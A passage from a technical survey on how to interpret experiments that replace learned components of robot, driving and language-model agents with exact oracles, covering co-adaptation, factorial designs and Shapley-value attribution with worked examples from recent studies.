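The new planner's images were closer to states that the original controller could reach, but success fell when the two worked together. Grislain and colleagues suggest that an image leaves out some details, such as the direction from which the arm should approach an object. The original controller had learned to infer these from images typical of human operators, and the new planner's images were different.

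The interaction is $2.89 - 2.45 - 2.86 + 2.69 = 0.27$ tasks, larger than the total gain of 0.20. A researcher who replaced only the planner would conclude that the new planner was worse. With the new controller, the new planner was better by only 0.03 tasks, so most of the total gain came from the controller.

The new controller's advantage depended on where its subgoals came from. When both controllers received subgoal images from human recordings instead of a planner, the original succeeded on 90.0% of single tasks and the new one on 87.6%.

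After three rounds of this training, the controller succeeded 92.1% of the time with its own planner and 91.2% with the images from human recordings. If those recordings were treated as a perfect planner, the learned planner would appear to outperform it. The difference is only about one and a half standard errors, so it is weaker evidence than the four pairings. The recordings also show what a human operator did, which may not be the best guide for this controller.

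### Driving with perfect predictions

Co-adaptation may also explain a strange result from self-driving research. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) studied planners that predict how other road users will move. Without retraining the planners, they either removed the predictions or replaced them with the true future movements. The table gives driving scores out of 100. In the ordinary scenarios shown here, other vehicles follow recorded paths, while in the difficult ones they react to the planner's car.

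| Planner | Scenarios | Learned predictions | Perfect predictions | No predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | Ordinary | 64.54 | 53.65 | 51.09 |
| DTPP | Difficult | 37.27 | 25.12 | 21.72 |
| DIPP | Ordinary | 73.35 | 74.19 | 49.58 |
| DIPP | Difficult | 21.25 | 12.90 | 13.07 |
| GameFormer | Ordinary | 34.99 | 33.92 | 30.24 |
| GameFormer | Difficult | 4.10 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

DTPP did only a little better with perfect predictions than with none. It ranks plans with a learned cost function, which may have come to rely on the errors in DTPP's usual predictions. The cost function may instead have relied on how those predictions change with the plan being considered, because the recorded paths used as perfect predictions are the same for every plan. Distelzweig and colleagues did not test the cause.

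Retraining the cost function on the true movements would help separate the explanations. If the score recovered with reacting traffic but not with recorded paths, the missing reactions would be the more likely cause. On the difficult scenarios, perfect predictions improved DTPP's collision scores, but its total score fell. The planner evidently used the predictions, but lost more on other parts of the score than it gained in safety.

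Replacing a component that trained jointly with the rest of a system can improve the system. UniAD is a driving system whose perception and planner trained together. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports tests that replaced UniAD's planner with a textbook planner, based on a standard route-search method, and kept the same perception. The average score rose from 26.6 to 45.4 in simulated scenarios with a stationary car in the way, and from 59.3 to 67.4 in those with no extra car. Any benefit that UniAD's planner got from training with its perception was too small to make up for its other weaknesses.

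### Controllers that never trained on the fault

A controller can't learn to correct for faults that were absent from its training. In *Estimate, Don't Imitate*, Shcherba, Abel and colleagues (2026) trained robot controllers on exact object positions from a simulator. They then froze the controllers and trained an estimator to infer those positions from camera images. Replacing the estimator with the simulator therefore restores the controller's training conditions. On all five tasks, exact positions gave the best success rate or came within half a point of it.

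The estimator did adapt to the controller. Besides penalising errors in its estimates, Shcherba and colleagues penalised the resulting errors in the controller's actions. For a small estimation error $e$, this second penalty is approximately

$$e^{\top} J^{\top} J\, e$$

where the matrix $J$ gives the change in each action for a small change in each estimated quantity. An error that barely affects the actions costs little, even if it is large.

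In one task, a robot arm tilts a tray to roll two balls to separate targets. The controller succeeded 28.9% of the time with an estimator trained only for accuracy, 64.1% with one whose training gradually shifted towards correct actions, and 84.6% with exact positions. The first estimator would therefore account for 56 points of loss under oracle substitution, and the second for 21. These losses are easier to interpret than the ones from DTPP because the controller had never depended on either estimator's faults.

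A frozen component can also work well with a better partner on a new task. *GHOST* (2026) describes a robot in which one policy sets subgoals and another carries them out. On towel folding, the robot succeeded 40% of the time when the subgoal policy had learned from demonstrations by people, and 90% when it had learned from 25 demonstrations on the robot. The policy that carried out the subgoals was the same in both cases. It had never trained on towel folding, so it had not learned to correct for bad subgoals on that task, and no such corrections could interfere when the subgoals improved.

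## Tests that control which states the remaining parts see

Suppose replacing a learned dynamics model with exact dynamics lowers an agent's success rate from 60% to 52%. The value function may be failing on end states that were absent from its training data. The learned model's errors may have been cancelling the value function's errors, as with plans P and Q in Section 2. Or the swap may have disabled something useful, such as an uncertainty penalty. The two success rates are consistent with all three explanations, and each needs a different fix.

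Five experimental designs help to separate them.

| Design | Question it answers | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run both a frozen and a retrained swap | How much of the change comes from letting the other components adapt? | Training the agent again with several random seeds |
| Log what the other components receive before and after the swap | Do those components make larger errors on the new inputs? | True values for the logged states |
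| Replace the component only at chosen states | Where are the errors that matter? | Control runs with other choices of states |
| Blend learned and exact outputs in steps | Does the score change gradually or abruptly? | A full evaluation at each step |
| Hold fixed whatever else the swap would change | What does better accuracy do by itself? | Running the learned component alongside the exact one |

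### Frozen and adaptation effects

Let $\hat{V}_{\hat{f}}$ be a value function trained with the learned dynamics and $\hat{V}_f$ one trained with the exact dynamics. The total effect of a retrained swap then splits into two parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
J(f, \hat{V}_f) - J(\hat{f}, \hat{V}_{\hat{f}}) ={}& \left[J(f, \hat{V}_{\hat{f}}) - J(\hat{f}, \hat{V}_{\hat{f}})\right] && \text{(frozen effect)} \\
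&+ \left[J(f, \hat{V}_f) - J(f, \hat{V}_{\hat{f}})\right] && \text{(adaptation effect)}
\end{aligned}$$

If the retrained agent succeeds on 80% of trials, the total effect is +20 points, the sum of a frozen effect of −8 and an adaptation effect of +28. A researcher who ran only the frozen swap would conclude that accurate dynamics hurt performance, and one who ran only the retrained swap would credit the dynamics model with all 20 points.

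The adaptation effect includes everything else that retraining changes, such as the random seed and the total amount of training, so a fair comparison needs a control agent retrained for just as long with the learned dynamics. If the control reaches 65%, about 5 of the 28 points probably aren't due to exact dynamics.

As in Section 2, the split depends on the order of the changes. Suppose the value function trained with exact dynamics scores only 50% when the agent plans with the learned model. Changing the value function first then lowers the score by 10 points, and switching to exact dynamics afterwards raises it by 30. With the old value function, the same switch lowers the score by 8 points.

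Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, use the same kind of split for agents built on language models. Developers often change a decision rule, such as when to issue a warning, together with what the agent can do after the warning. When the two changes interact, the split again depends on which comes first.

The four robot-arm pairings in Section 7 are a real example. With the original controller, the new planner lowered the average by 0.24 tasks. Then switching to the new controller raised it by 0.44.

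Some components can't stay frozen when another part is swapped. Sommer and Schilling's learned planner uses values and gradients computed through a particular dynamics model. The scale and structure of those values and gradients depend on the model's internal encoding, so the planner needs retraining for each model.

A compromise is to retrain only the neighbouring parts. *LatBridge* (2026) does this for language models that communicate through their internal representations instead of text. After a developer replaces one model, the method adapts the interface next to it and reuses the interface on the other side. Limiting retraining in the same way in an agent would make the effect of adaptation easier to interpret, because fewer weights could have caused it.

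### What retraining hides

A retrained agent is a different agent, so its score measures the design but doesn't show why the original agent failed on particular trials. In Section 4, for example, agents trained with exact dynamics and no penalty failed because their values exploded. The original agent's values didn't explode, and it scored 115, so exploding values can't explain any mistakes it made.

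Comparing outcomes trial by trial recovers some of the information that the success rate leaves out. Suppose the original agent fails on 40 of 100 trials and the retrained one fails on 20, a success rate of 80%. If all 20 are among the original 40, retraining repaired half the old failures and caused no new ones. If only 5 are, it repaired 35 and caused 15 new ones.

Retraining an encoder can also change how a goal cost ranks plans, even when the dynamics model is exact in both the old and new coordinates. Suppose the encoder places the agent at (0, 0), one goal at (1, 0) and another at (0, 2), so the first goal is closer. If retraining multiplies the first coordinate by 3, the first goal moves to (3, 0) and the second is now closer.

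Sommer and Schilling prove a general version of this. If the directions from the current state to two goals are linearly independent, two equally exact models can differ on which goal is closer, and by any ratio. When a retrained swap also retrains the encoder, its gain may therefore come from distances that happen to be better. Freezing the encoder avoids this but keeps any faults it already has.

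### Measuring errors on both sets of states

A researcher can test for substitution-induced shift directly by logging the end states that the planner sends to the value function before and after a frozen swap. They then find the true values of a sample from each set and measure the value function's error on both samples. The value function's weights don't change, so any difference in average error comes from the states.

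In the running example, suppose the value function's error averages 2 units of return on end states like those in its training data and 12 on unfamiliar ones.

| End states | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned dynamics | 90% | 10% | 3 |
| Exact dynamics, same starting states and action sequences | 70% | 30% | 5 |
| Exact dynamics, agent running freely | 50% | 50% | 7 |

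The average error rises from 3 to 7, so the estimated shift is 4 units. Two of those units appear as soon as the exact model predicts the outcomes of the same plans, and the other two appear because the agent chooses different plans and reaches different places. This would make shift a credible explanation for the 8-point loss in the frozen swap. If the error had stayed at 3, cancelling errors or a lost penalty would be more likely explanations.

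If a retrained value function has an average error close to 3 on the last set of states and the score recovers, the case for shift becomes stronger.

Estimating true values takes a lot of simulation. With 1,000 sampled states, 10 runs from each and 1,000 steps per run, the test takes 10 million simulator steps. The researcher also has to define the true values for both sets of states under the same policy, since the agent may act differently after the swap.

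Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured value errors before and after adding a planner to their agent, MR.Q. MR.Q normally acts through a policy network and learns a dynamics model only to form useful internal representations. When they gave it TD-MPC2's planner, its score fell on 16 of 17 tasks. The same planner improved TD-MPC2 on 12 of those tasks, although the two agents' dynamics models were about equally accurate.

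With the planner, MR.Q's value estimates were too high on nearly every task. The overestimate was smallest on Ant, the one task where the planner helped. Chang and colleagues then built an agent that uses the lowest of ten value estimates and has a few smaller changes. On the OpenAI Gym tasks, where 1 is the score of a standard model-free algorithm, the new agent averaged 1.54, compared with 0.67 for MR.Q with the planner and 1.46 for MR.Q without one.

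Those results make value errors a convincing explanation, but they don't isolate the effect of new states. The planner acted throughout training, so it also changed the value function's weights. Adding the planner to an already trained MR.Q would show how much the new states alone increase the value error.

Average error is also a poor guide to whether the agent chooses a different plan (Section 2), so it helps to measure rankings too. For a planner with a goal cost, *CARE-WM* describes a way to do this. The researcher executes each candidate plan from the same simulator state and computes two rank correlations:

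- Between the predicted goal cost and the goal cost of the real outcome. A low figure means that dynamics errors are disturbing the ranking.
- Between the goal cost of the real outcome and the physical cost of the task. A low figure means that the ranking would be poor even with exact dynamics.

*CARE-WM* computes these separately for each start and goal before averaging, because a planner only ranks plans for the same problem.

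Researchers should log candidate plans from later rounds of the search as well as the random ones from the start. *Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning* (2026) tested three goal costs on Push-T with the simulator as the dynamics model. On random candidates from the start of the search, the rank correlation with true distance was 0.53 to 0.68 for a cost based on overlapping heatmaps, and 0.09 to 0.27 for the other two. But planning with the heatmap cost solved 139 of 150 goals, compared with 141 and 130 for the others. How well each cost ranked random plans evidently did little to predict which would work best by the end of the search.

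The measurement should also match how the agent uses the component. In *Progress Predicts Policy*, Zhong and Lee (2026) trained a score for a robot's progress through a task and chose actions by following the score's gradient. When they trained the score only on progress labels, its gradients matched the expert's actions only weakly. Testing the score's values on states from the demonstrations would not have revealed this fault, because it ranked those states almost perfectly.

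### Replacing a component at chosen states only

An oracle for a few states takes much less work to build than one for every state. This makes it possible to test even a value function, as in the experiment from Section 4 that corrected only 0.4% of the states.

The researcher first picks a rule for choosing states, such as all states in which the gripper touches the cube. The agent uses the exact component in those states and the learned one everywhere else. One control run uses the learned component in the chosen states and the exact one everywhere else. Another uses the exact component in an equally large random set of states. If correcting the contact states recovers most of the loss and the two controls recover little, the loss probably comes mainly from errors in the contact states.

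If the rule comes from inspecting failures, the test should use different trials. Otherwise, the rule may fit chance features of the trials that suggested it.

Correcting only some of a value function's estimates can turn a harmless error into a harmful one. Suppose plans P and Q are worth 10 and 8, and the value function overrates both by 100. The planner compares 110 with 108 and correctly chooses P. If the researcher corrects only the value of P's end state, the scores become 10 and 108, and the planner chooses Q. The agent loses 2 points even though the corrected value is right. Correcting the end-state values of all the plans being compared avoids this problem.

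A researcher can also correct a single decision. *PhyLatent* (2026) examines three failed decisions by LeWM, the planner from Section 5, on the cube task. For each one, it restores the simulator to the moment of the decision and executes candidate plans. It then compares each plan's predicted goal cost with the cost of the image the plan actually produces.

If the costs computed from the real images rank a successful plan first, wrong predictions caused the bad choice at that moment. If those costs still favour a failing plan, exact dynamics would not have helped with those candidates. This test gives direct evidence about the original failure, which a retrained swap can't provide. Estimating how common each cause is would require running the test on randomly chosen decisions, including successful ones, rather than on three selected failures.

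### Blending learned and exact outputs

Instead of making a component exact all at once, a researcher can improve it gradually. For a dynamics model, the blended prediction is

$$\hat{s}_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{f}(s,a) + \alpha\, f(s,a)$$

where $\alpha = 0$ gives the learned model and $\alpha = 1$ the exact one. At $\alpha = 0.5$, every one-step error is half its original size. The learned-to-true curve in Section 4 used this method.

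The table shows such curves for the examples in Section 2, giving the agent's true return as the dynamics error in plan Q's score shrinks and the value error stays the same.

| Pattern | α = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One faulty component | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cancellation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Masking | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With one faulty component, a 40% cut in the dynamics error is enough for the full gain, so nobody needs a perfect model. Under cancellation, small improvements are harmless but larger ones make the agent worse. Under masking, the curve is flat, just as it would be if the dynamics model were already good enough. More steps along the curve won't tell those two apart. (In a real agent, averaging over many decisions would turn the sudden jumps into slopes.)

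Blends can create impossible states. If the learned model predicts that a cube is in the gripper and the simulator predicts that it is on the table, the halfway blend puts the cube in midair between the two. The value function may fail on this blend even if it handles both original predictions well.

Using the exact prediction with probability $\alpha$ at each step avoids floating cubes, but even at $\alpha = 0.8$, only about a third of five-step rollouts use it at every step. Random switching may also make retraining less stable. *Deterministic Continuous Replacement* (2025), a study of replacing modules in a trained neural network, reports that switching randomly between old and new modules makes the gradients noisier and recovery uneven.

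Real models rarely improve by shrinking every error equally. The depth model in Section 7 became more accurate nearby and less accurate far away. Blending its output with exact depth would not reproduce that change. Testing models trained on increasing amounts of data is a useful second check, since their gains are closer to the improvements a team could make.

### Holding the rest of the agent fixed

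Other parts of an agent often depend on the component being replaced. For example, a learned dynamics model may supply an uncertainty penalty, a rule for ending rollouts or the predicted rewards, and replacing the model can change all of them.

The remedy is to keep the learned model running and take only the next states from the simulator. The missing run in Section 4 would keep the old penalty this way. If the agent ends rollouts when its models disagree, disagreement among the old models should still determine when a rollout ends.

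Gao and colleagues followed this principle in Section 5, where they changed only LeWM's predictions. The simulator-based planner in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) changes both the predictions and the cost function. It scores plans by the distance between simulator states, whereas the learned planner compares encodings. The gap between the two planners therefore reflects both changes.

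Another comparison in the same paper has fewer confounds, because both conditions use exact dynamics, the same cost function and five-step plans. Across sixteen tasks, moving the target from twenty steps ahead to five turned 165 failures into successes and caused no new failures. So a plan that is too short for its target can fail even when its predictions are exact.

Such controls are rare in research on language-model agents. Zhang and Chang examined 33 comparisons in which researchers replaced part of an agent and ran complete tasks. In only nine, the researchers documented that the agent's options after the replaced decision stayed the same. Zhang and Chang selected the comparisons deliberately rather than at random, so this proportion isn't an estimate for the whole field.

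Panthi and Abdelfattah gave an agent a monitor that issued warnings, together with information on how to recover, and task completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a further experiment, they compared the monitor with a placebo that gave the same number of warnings at other times. The monitor's timing added only 0.88 points (95% interval −4.39 to 6.14). The recovery information therefore seems to explain most of the gain, and improving the monitor's timing might help little.

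A researcher can also run a placebo test on a dynamics model by replacing it with another learned model that has the same design and accuracy but a different random seed. If the score falls as much as it did with the exact model, the drop probably happened because the other components relied on quirks of the original model, not because accuracy changed. *Deterministic Continuous Replacement* uses a similar control, replacing attention modules with freshly initialised ones of the same type so that a difference in type can't explain the disruption.

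Holding everything else fixed can also understate the value of a better model, because an old penalty may steer the agent away from states where the exact model is reliable. A second run with the penalty retuned is therefore worth reporting alongside the first.

### When a swap changes nothing

Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, argues that if replacing a learned component with an exact one raises the score, the learned component was a bottleneck. If the score stays the same, the component may be unimportant, or a later component may be failing to use the improvement. Alzahrani therefore classes an unchanged score as unresolved whenever a later component could hide the improvement.

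The case study is an agent that invests in a simulated market with ten assets. The market switches between hidden regimes (bull, stagnation and crisis). A detector estimates the current regime from past returns, a generator produces 512 scenarios for the next period, and an optimiser chooses the portfolio. The score is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility.

| Change | Effect on the Sharpe ratio |
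|---|---|
| Give the generator the true regime | +0.041 ± 0.153 |
| Bypass the generator with clean market data from the true regime | +0.68 |
| Remove the limit on trading | −0.09 |
| Shrink the estimates of average returns | −0.37 |
| Use 4,096 scenarios | −0.03 |

The first result comes from 16 paired runs. The bypass raised the ratio from 0.465 to 1.141 over 10 runs, compared with a baseline that already had the true regime.

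The detector was poor, recognising as few as 7% of crisis days in markets with more extreme returns. It looks good enough on the first row alone because the generator was masking the problem. Even when given the true regime, the generator produced scenarios that reproduced only 29% of the real difference in average returns between bull markets and crises, so most of the benefit of a better detector would have been lost.

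Alzahrani also checked whether the optimiser responded to its inputs. Replacing bull-market scenarios with crisis scenarios changed its portfolio by slightly more than the ideal amount and in roughly the right direction. When a swap has no effect, a good follow-up is to give the next component clearly different inputs and see whether its output changes. In a related test in *LatBridge*, accuracy fell steadily as the researchers replaced more of the information passed between models, so the receiving model must have been using that information.

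A result of no change can still be useful. The interval for the true regime runs from about −0.11 to +0.19, so repairing only the detector is unlikely to bring a large gain with this generator. The result doesn't show how much the detector would matter with a better generator.

The +0.68 from the successful swap assumes perfect detection, because every run that bypassed the generator used the true regime. Clean data from the regime the detector guesses might help far less, but Alzahrani did not run that combination. A successful swap also doesn't rule out faults in the other components, because in the joint effect from Section 2, repairing either of two components recovers the whole loss.

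Partly repairing the generator did not bring the gain that an exact one did, as with the depth model in Section 7. The generator's scenarios originally reproduced 47% of the true difference between bull markets and crises. Changes to its training raised this to 186%, an overshoot, and the Sharpe ratio rose by only 0.075 ± 0.174.

This is a single-author study of a synthetic market, and Alzahrani built the agent for the purpose. The numbers may not carry over to other agents, but the rule for null results doesn't depend on them, since masking is possible wherever one component feeds another. (Section 9 covers a factorial test from the same study.)

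Section 5 showed that a search can fail even with exact dynamics, and an exact value function may not rescue it. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which one of ten actions moves the agent forward and the other nine trap it forever. The only reward is at the end. If a planner samples $m$ random sequences of $n$ actions, the chance that at least one avoids the trap is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10^n}\right)^m$$

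With 1,000 sequences of ten actions, this chance is about one in ten million, so the planner would mask the effect of repairing any component it uses. With three-action sequences, the chance rises to 63%.

The evaluation can also hide a real improvement. When Alzahrani let an investor with perfect knowledge of the regime choose only between two standard portfolios, that knowledge raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.07 ± 0.08. With a separate portfolio for each regime, the increase was 0.28 ± 0.08. Similarly, if a robot can't grip tightly enough to lift a cube, no dynamics model could raise its score on a lifting task.

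## Swapping parts in combination and dividing the blame

If one fault can hide the benefit of repairing another, researchers can repair both and measure again. An agent with $k$ components, each either learned or exact, has $2^k$ combinations to test. Researchers seldom test them all, and the combinations they skip limit what they can conclude.

### Which combinations to run

| Design | Combinations it runs | Number for four components | What it leaves unmeasured |
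|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | The original agent, then each exact component by itself | 5 | Whether the repairs help or hinder each other |
| Cumulative | The original agent, then exact components added one after another | 5 | What each would contribute at another point in the order |
| Full factorial | Every combination | 16 | No combination, but the sampling error can be large |

*Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of the cumulative design. The robot must grasp a moving object, but its policy has only learned to grasp stationary ones. The method estimates the object's velocity from camera images and predicts where the object will be when the gripper closes. It then edits the camera image to show the object there, and the policy plans a grasp as if the object were stationary.

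Errors can enter through the velocity estimate or the edited image. To see how much better the robot could do without them, the experiment first supplied the true velocity, then also replaced the edited images with ones rendered by the simulator. The table gives success rates in percent for two policies on the same 300 scenes.

| Policy | Neither exact | Exact velocity | Exact velocity and images |
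|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 83.33 | 92.33 | 94.00 |
| ImageWAM | 78.67 | 90.00 | 93.67 |

With FastWAM, exact velocity adds 9.00 points, and exact images then add another 1.67. The 84% of the loss attributed to the velocity estimate may depend on this order, because exact images were tested only with exact velocity. No run combined the estimated velocity with simulator images, which would show the object cleanly but in the wrongly predicted place.

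If that run scored 85%, the two effects would add exactly. If it scored 90%, putting in exact images first would raise the score by 6.67 points, and adding exact velocity would then raise it by only 4.00. The three published scores are compatible with either result, but they do support Park and colleagues' claim that the method has room to improve.

The 1.67 points are also only five scenes out of 300. Even if the exact images turned five failures into successes and caused no new failures, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. The ranking depends on the measure. A second score counts the trials in which both grippers closed on the object and stayed in contact with it. On that score, exact velocity adds 0.67 points for FastWAM and exact images add 2.67.

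Park and colleagues also removed stages of their method one at a time. Making the robot wait until planning had finished lowered the success rate by 33.0 points, and planning from the robot's current pose instead of a familiar one lowered it by 31.7. Nobody tested the agent with both stages removed. If the two losses added, its success rate would be 18.7%, but they may overlap, because a scene that fails when either stage is removed would count only once when both are.

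### Interaction terms and Shapley values

With a full factorial, a researcher can work out how much of the gain comes from each component alone and how much needs several together. Let $v(S)$ be the agent's score when the components in the set $S$ are exact and the rest are learned. Every set of components $T$ then has its own interaction term, which adds some scores and subtracts others:

$$m(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} v(S)\,(-1)^{|T|-|S|}$$

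where $|T|$ is the number of components in $T$. The score with all of $T$ exact gets a plus sign, scores with one component fewer get a minus sign, and the signs keep alternating. For a single component $a$, the formula gives $v(\{a\}) - v(\varnothing)$, the gain from swapping that component alone. For two, it gives the interaction from Section 2. For three, writing $v(ab)$ for the score with $a$ and $b$ exact, it gives

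$$m(abc) = v(abc) - v(ab) - v(ac) - v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) - v(\varnothing)$$

The gain from any combination is exactly the sum of the terms for all its nonempty subsets.

A Shapley value turns these terms into one number per component by dividing each term equally among the components it involves:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

This equals the component's average effect over all possible orders of swapping in the components, and the components' values add up to the total gain.

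On the farthest Two-Room goals from Section 5, the success rate was 24% for the original planner, 19% with exact dynamics, 94% with the graph cost and 100% with both. The terms are therefore $-5$ for the dynamics, $+70$ for the cost and $+11$ for the pair. Half of the 11 goes to each component:

$$\phi_{\text{dynamics}} = -5 + 5.5 = 0.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{cost}} = 70 + 5.5 = 75.5$$

The two values sum to the total gain of 76 points. But exact dynamics never changed the success rate by 0.5 points. They lowered it by 5 with the old cost and raised it by 6 with the graph cost. The same calculation for all nine of the settings that You and colleagues tested gives:

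| Task | Steps to goal | Effect of exact dynamics, old cost | Effect of exact dynamics, graph cost | Shapley value, dynamics | Shapley value, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 25 | −8 | 0 | −4 | 12 |
| Two-Room | 50 | −7 | 0 | −3.5 | 38.5 |
| Two-Room | 75 | −5 | 6 | 0.5 | 75.5 |
| Cube | 25 | 12 | 17 | 14.5 | 17.5 |
| Cube | 50 | 8 | 18 | 13 | 14 |
| Cube | 100 | 7 | 24 | 15.5 | 27.5 |
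| Push-T | 25 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Push-T | 50 | 15 | 23 | 19 | 22 |
| Push-T | 100 | −1 | 8 | 3.5 | 18.5 |

The cost accounts for nearly all of the gain on Two-Room, while the two components contribute similar amounts on nearer Cube goals. These figures divide only the gain the experiment achieved. On the farthest Cube goals, the original planner failed on 69% of pairs and the two repairs recovered 43 percentage points, leaving 26 points of failure that are assigned to neither component.

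The graph cost is also not an oracle, so the figures depend on its quality. When You and colleagues built the graph from each image's 60 nearest neighbours instead of 15, some links crossed the wall, and success on the farthest Two-Room goals with learned dynamics fell from 95.7% to 45.0%. An analysis using that graph would have assigned much less of the blame to the original cost.

### Equal division is a convention

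The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for dividing the proceeds when several players cooperate. It is the only rule that satisfies a short list of conditions, such as giving equal amounts to players who contribute equally in every combination. Because those conditions concern fair division, satisfying them does not establish which component caused the agent to fail.

The examples from Section 2 show how much information we lose by dividing the blame. Each row gives the change in the agent's return from making one or both components exact, followed by the Shapley values.

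| Pattern | Exact dynamics only | Exact value function only | Both exact | Shapley value, dynamics | Shapley value, value function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Masking | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint effect | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One faulty component | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Masking and the joint effect have identical Shapley values, although masking takes both repairs to fix and the joint effect takes only one. Under cancellation, the exact value function has a Shapley value of 1 point, even though the original agent already made the best choice.

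A team planning its next repair should therefore look at how that repair would affect the agent it has now. For the farthest Two-Room goals, the repair takes away 5 points if the old cost stays and adds 6 if the graph cost goes in first.

### A large value with almost no separate effect

Some of the most complete factorial studies use agents built on language models, whose components can often be replaced without retraining. *CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning had greatly improved these agents, and the study aimed to find out which of their skills had improved.

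They divided the agent's output into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search again or answer, writing the search query, and writing the answer. Either the trained model or its untrained original could fill each role, which gives 16 combinations. The two models took turns within one attempt, each continuing from everything written so far, and the search engine responded to the queries they actually wrote. The arithmetic for dividing the blame is the same as it is with oracles, although none of these components is one.

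They ran every combination on the same 1,000 questions from each of two question-answering datasets. The table shows how the Shapley value for reasoning adds up for two models on one of the datasets, Natural Questions. The score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer.

| Model | Total gain | Reasoning alone | Share of two-role terms | Share of three-role terms | Share of four-role term | Shapley value |
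|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 29.4 | 18.8 | −0.7 | 2.9 | −0.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 31.6 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 10.3 |

The trained reasoning was mostly useful on its own in the Qwen model, but in the Llama model most of its value of 10.3 points came from combinations with other parts. Testing one part at a time would have missed the value of both trained reasoning and trained decisions in the Llama agent, because the reasoning alone added 0.1 points and the decisions alone made the agent 2.5 points worse. The two together had an interaction of +8.8.

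The Llama values are also poor predictors of the gain from partial repairs. Reasoning and answer writing have the two largest values, 10.3 and 10.8, which sum to 21.1. But replacing just these two gains only 9.2 points, the sum of their individual terms (0.1 and 7.0) and their interaction (2.1).

Interaction terms for three or more roles are easy to misread, because a term can be positive even when the roles together gain much less than the sum of their separate gains. In a third model, Qwen2.5-3B instruct, the separate gains from reasoning, decisions and answers were 11.0, 6.2 and 13.8, a total of 31.0. The interactions between pairs were all negative and took away 18.7, leaving a predicted gain of 12.3. The actual gain from all three was 20.0, so the three-way term was +7.7. It is positive only because the roles overlapped less than the pairs suggested.

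Finding out why a role has a large value took other experiments. In Qwen2.5-7B base, answer writing received 38% of the total gain. When Chandradevan and colleagues switched to a more lenient score that did not require an exact match, its share fell to −5%. Training had mostly taught the model to put its answers in the expected format. They also replaced the trained decisions of two agents with a fixed number of searches for every question. The best fixed number matched the trained agent to within a point, so those agents had probably learned how many searches the dataset needs on average, and not when they had found enough evidence. (They chose that number on the test questions, which slightly favours it.)

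### More components, lower scores

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to a language-model agent: planning, tool use, memory, a set format for reasoning, and reflection after each step. On 100 school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, Llama-3.1-8B did best with three of the five additions.

| Components | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.22 |
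| Tool use, reasoning format, reflection | 0.43 |
| Tool use, reasoning format, reflection, memory | 0.42 |
| All five | 0.24 |

Planning has a Shapley value of −0.057 here, which means it lowers accuracy modestly on average. But removing planning from the agent with all five components raises accuracy by 0.18, from 0.24 to 0.42. The Shapley value is much smaller because it also averages in combinations where planning did little harm. For a developer who already has the full agent, 0.18 is the relevant figure.

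Choosing the best of 32 combinations also favors those that scored well by luck, as happens when a planner picks the best of many plans (Section 3). The 95% intervals are wide, running from 0.33 to 0.53 for the best three components and from 0.16 to 0.32 for all five. Liu checked this more thoroughly on the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, where tool use alone had scored best. Its lead over all five components shrank from 0.074 in the first run to 0.056 over ten runs, but remained ($p = 0.023$).

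On HotpotQA, Liu also fitted two formulas to the 32 scores. One gave each component a fixed effect, and the other added a term for every pair. The simpler formula better predicted the score of a combination left out of the fit, explaining 87% of the variation compared with 75%. Liu concludes that developers can judge these components independently, but this goes too far. Combinations with tool use averaged 0.204 and those without averaged 0.043, so any formula that includes tool use will explain most of the variation. Developers have to choose among the tool-using agents, whose scores differ much less. The formula with pairs also had to estimate 16 numbers from 32 scores, so it could have predicted worse because of noise even if the interactions were real.

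*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is probably the earliest such study of language-model agents. It reports that nobody had used Shapley values for this before. The agent has modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. By default, all four run on Llama3-8b-instruct, a small model chosen for its moderate success rate. To evaluate another model, the researchers put it into every combination of the four modules and measure the success rate on a benchmark of more than 1,500 tasks, such as shopping, booking flights, proving theorems and controlling a robot.

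A module's Shapley value in this design measures how much better the new model does that module's job than Llama3-8b-instruct, the default model, when the other jobs are divided between the same two models. A small value for planning could mean that planning hardly matters, that Llama3-8b-instruct already plans well enough, or that the new model plans just as badly. The values would change if the default model were stronger.

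Yang and colleagues report that combining modules with high Shapley values reliably improves performance. Liu's results partly agree. On GSM8K, every component except planning has a positive value, and those four together score 0.42, nearly the best result. On HotpotQA, the three components with positive values together score 0.220, compared with 0.233 for tool use alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So Shapley values can be a reasonable guide to which components to keep, even where they poorly predict the effect of a particular change.

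### Why interactions need so many episodes

Alzahrani's investment agent from Section 8 shows how hard it is to establish an interaction. The scenario generator affects the portfolio in three ways: through the scenarios themselves, through their average returns and through their covariances. Alzahrani replaced each with clean data in all eight combinations, using six simulated markets. Clean covariances changed almost nothing. The other results were:

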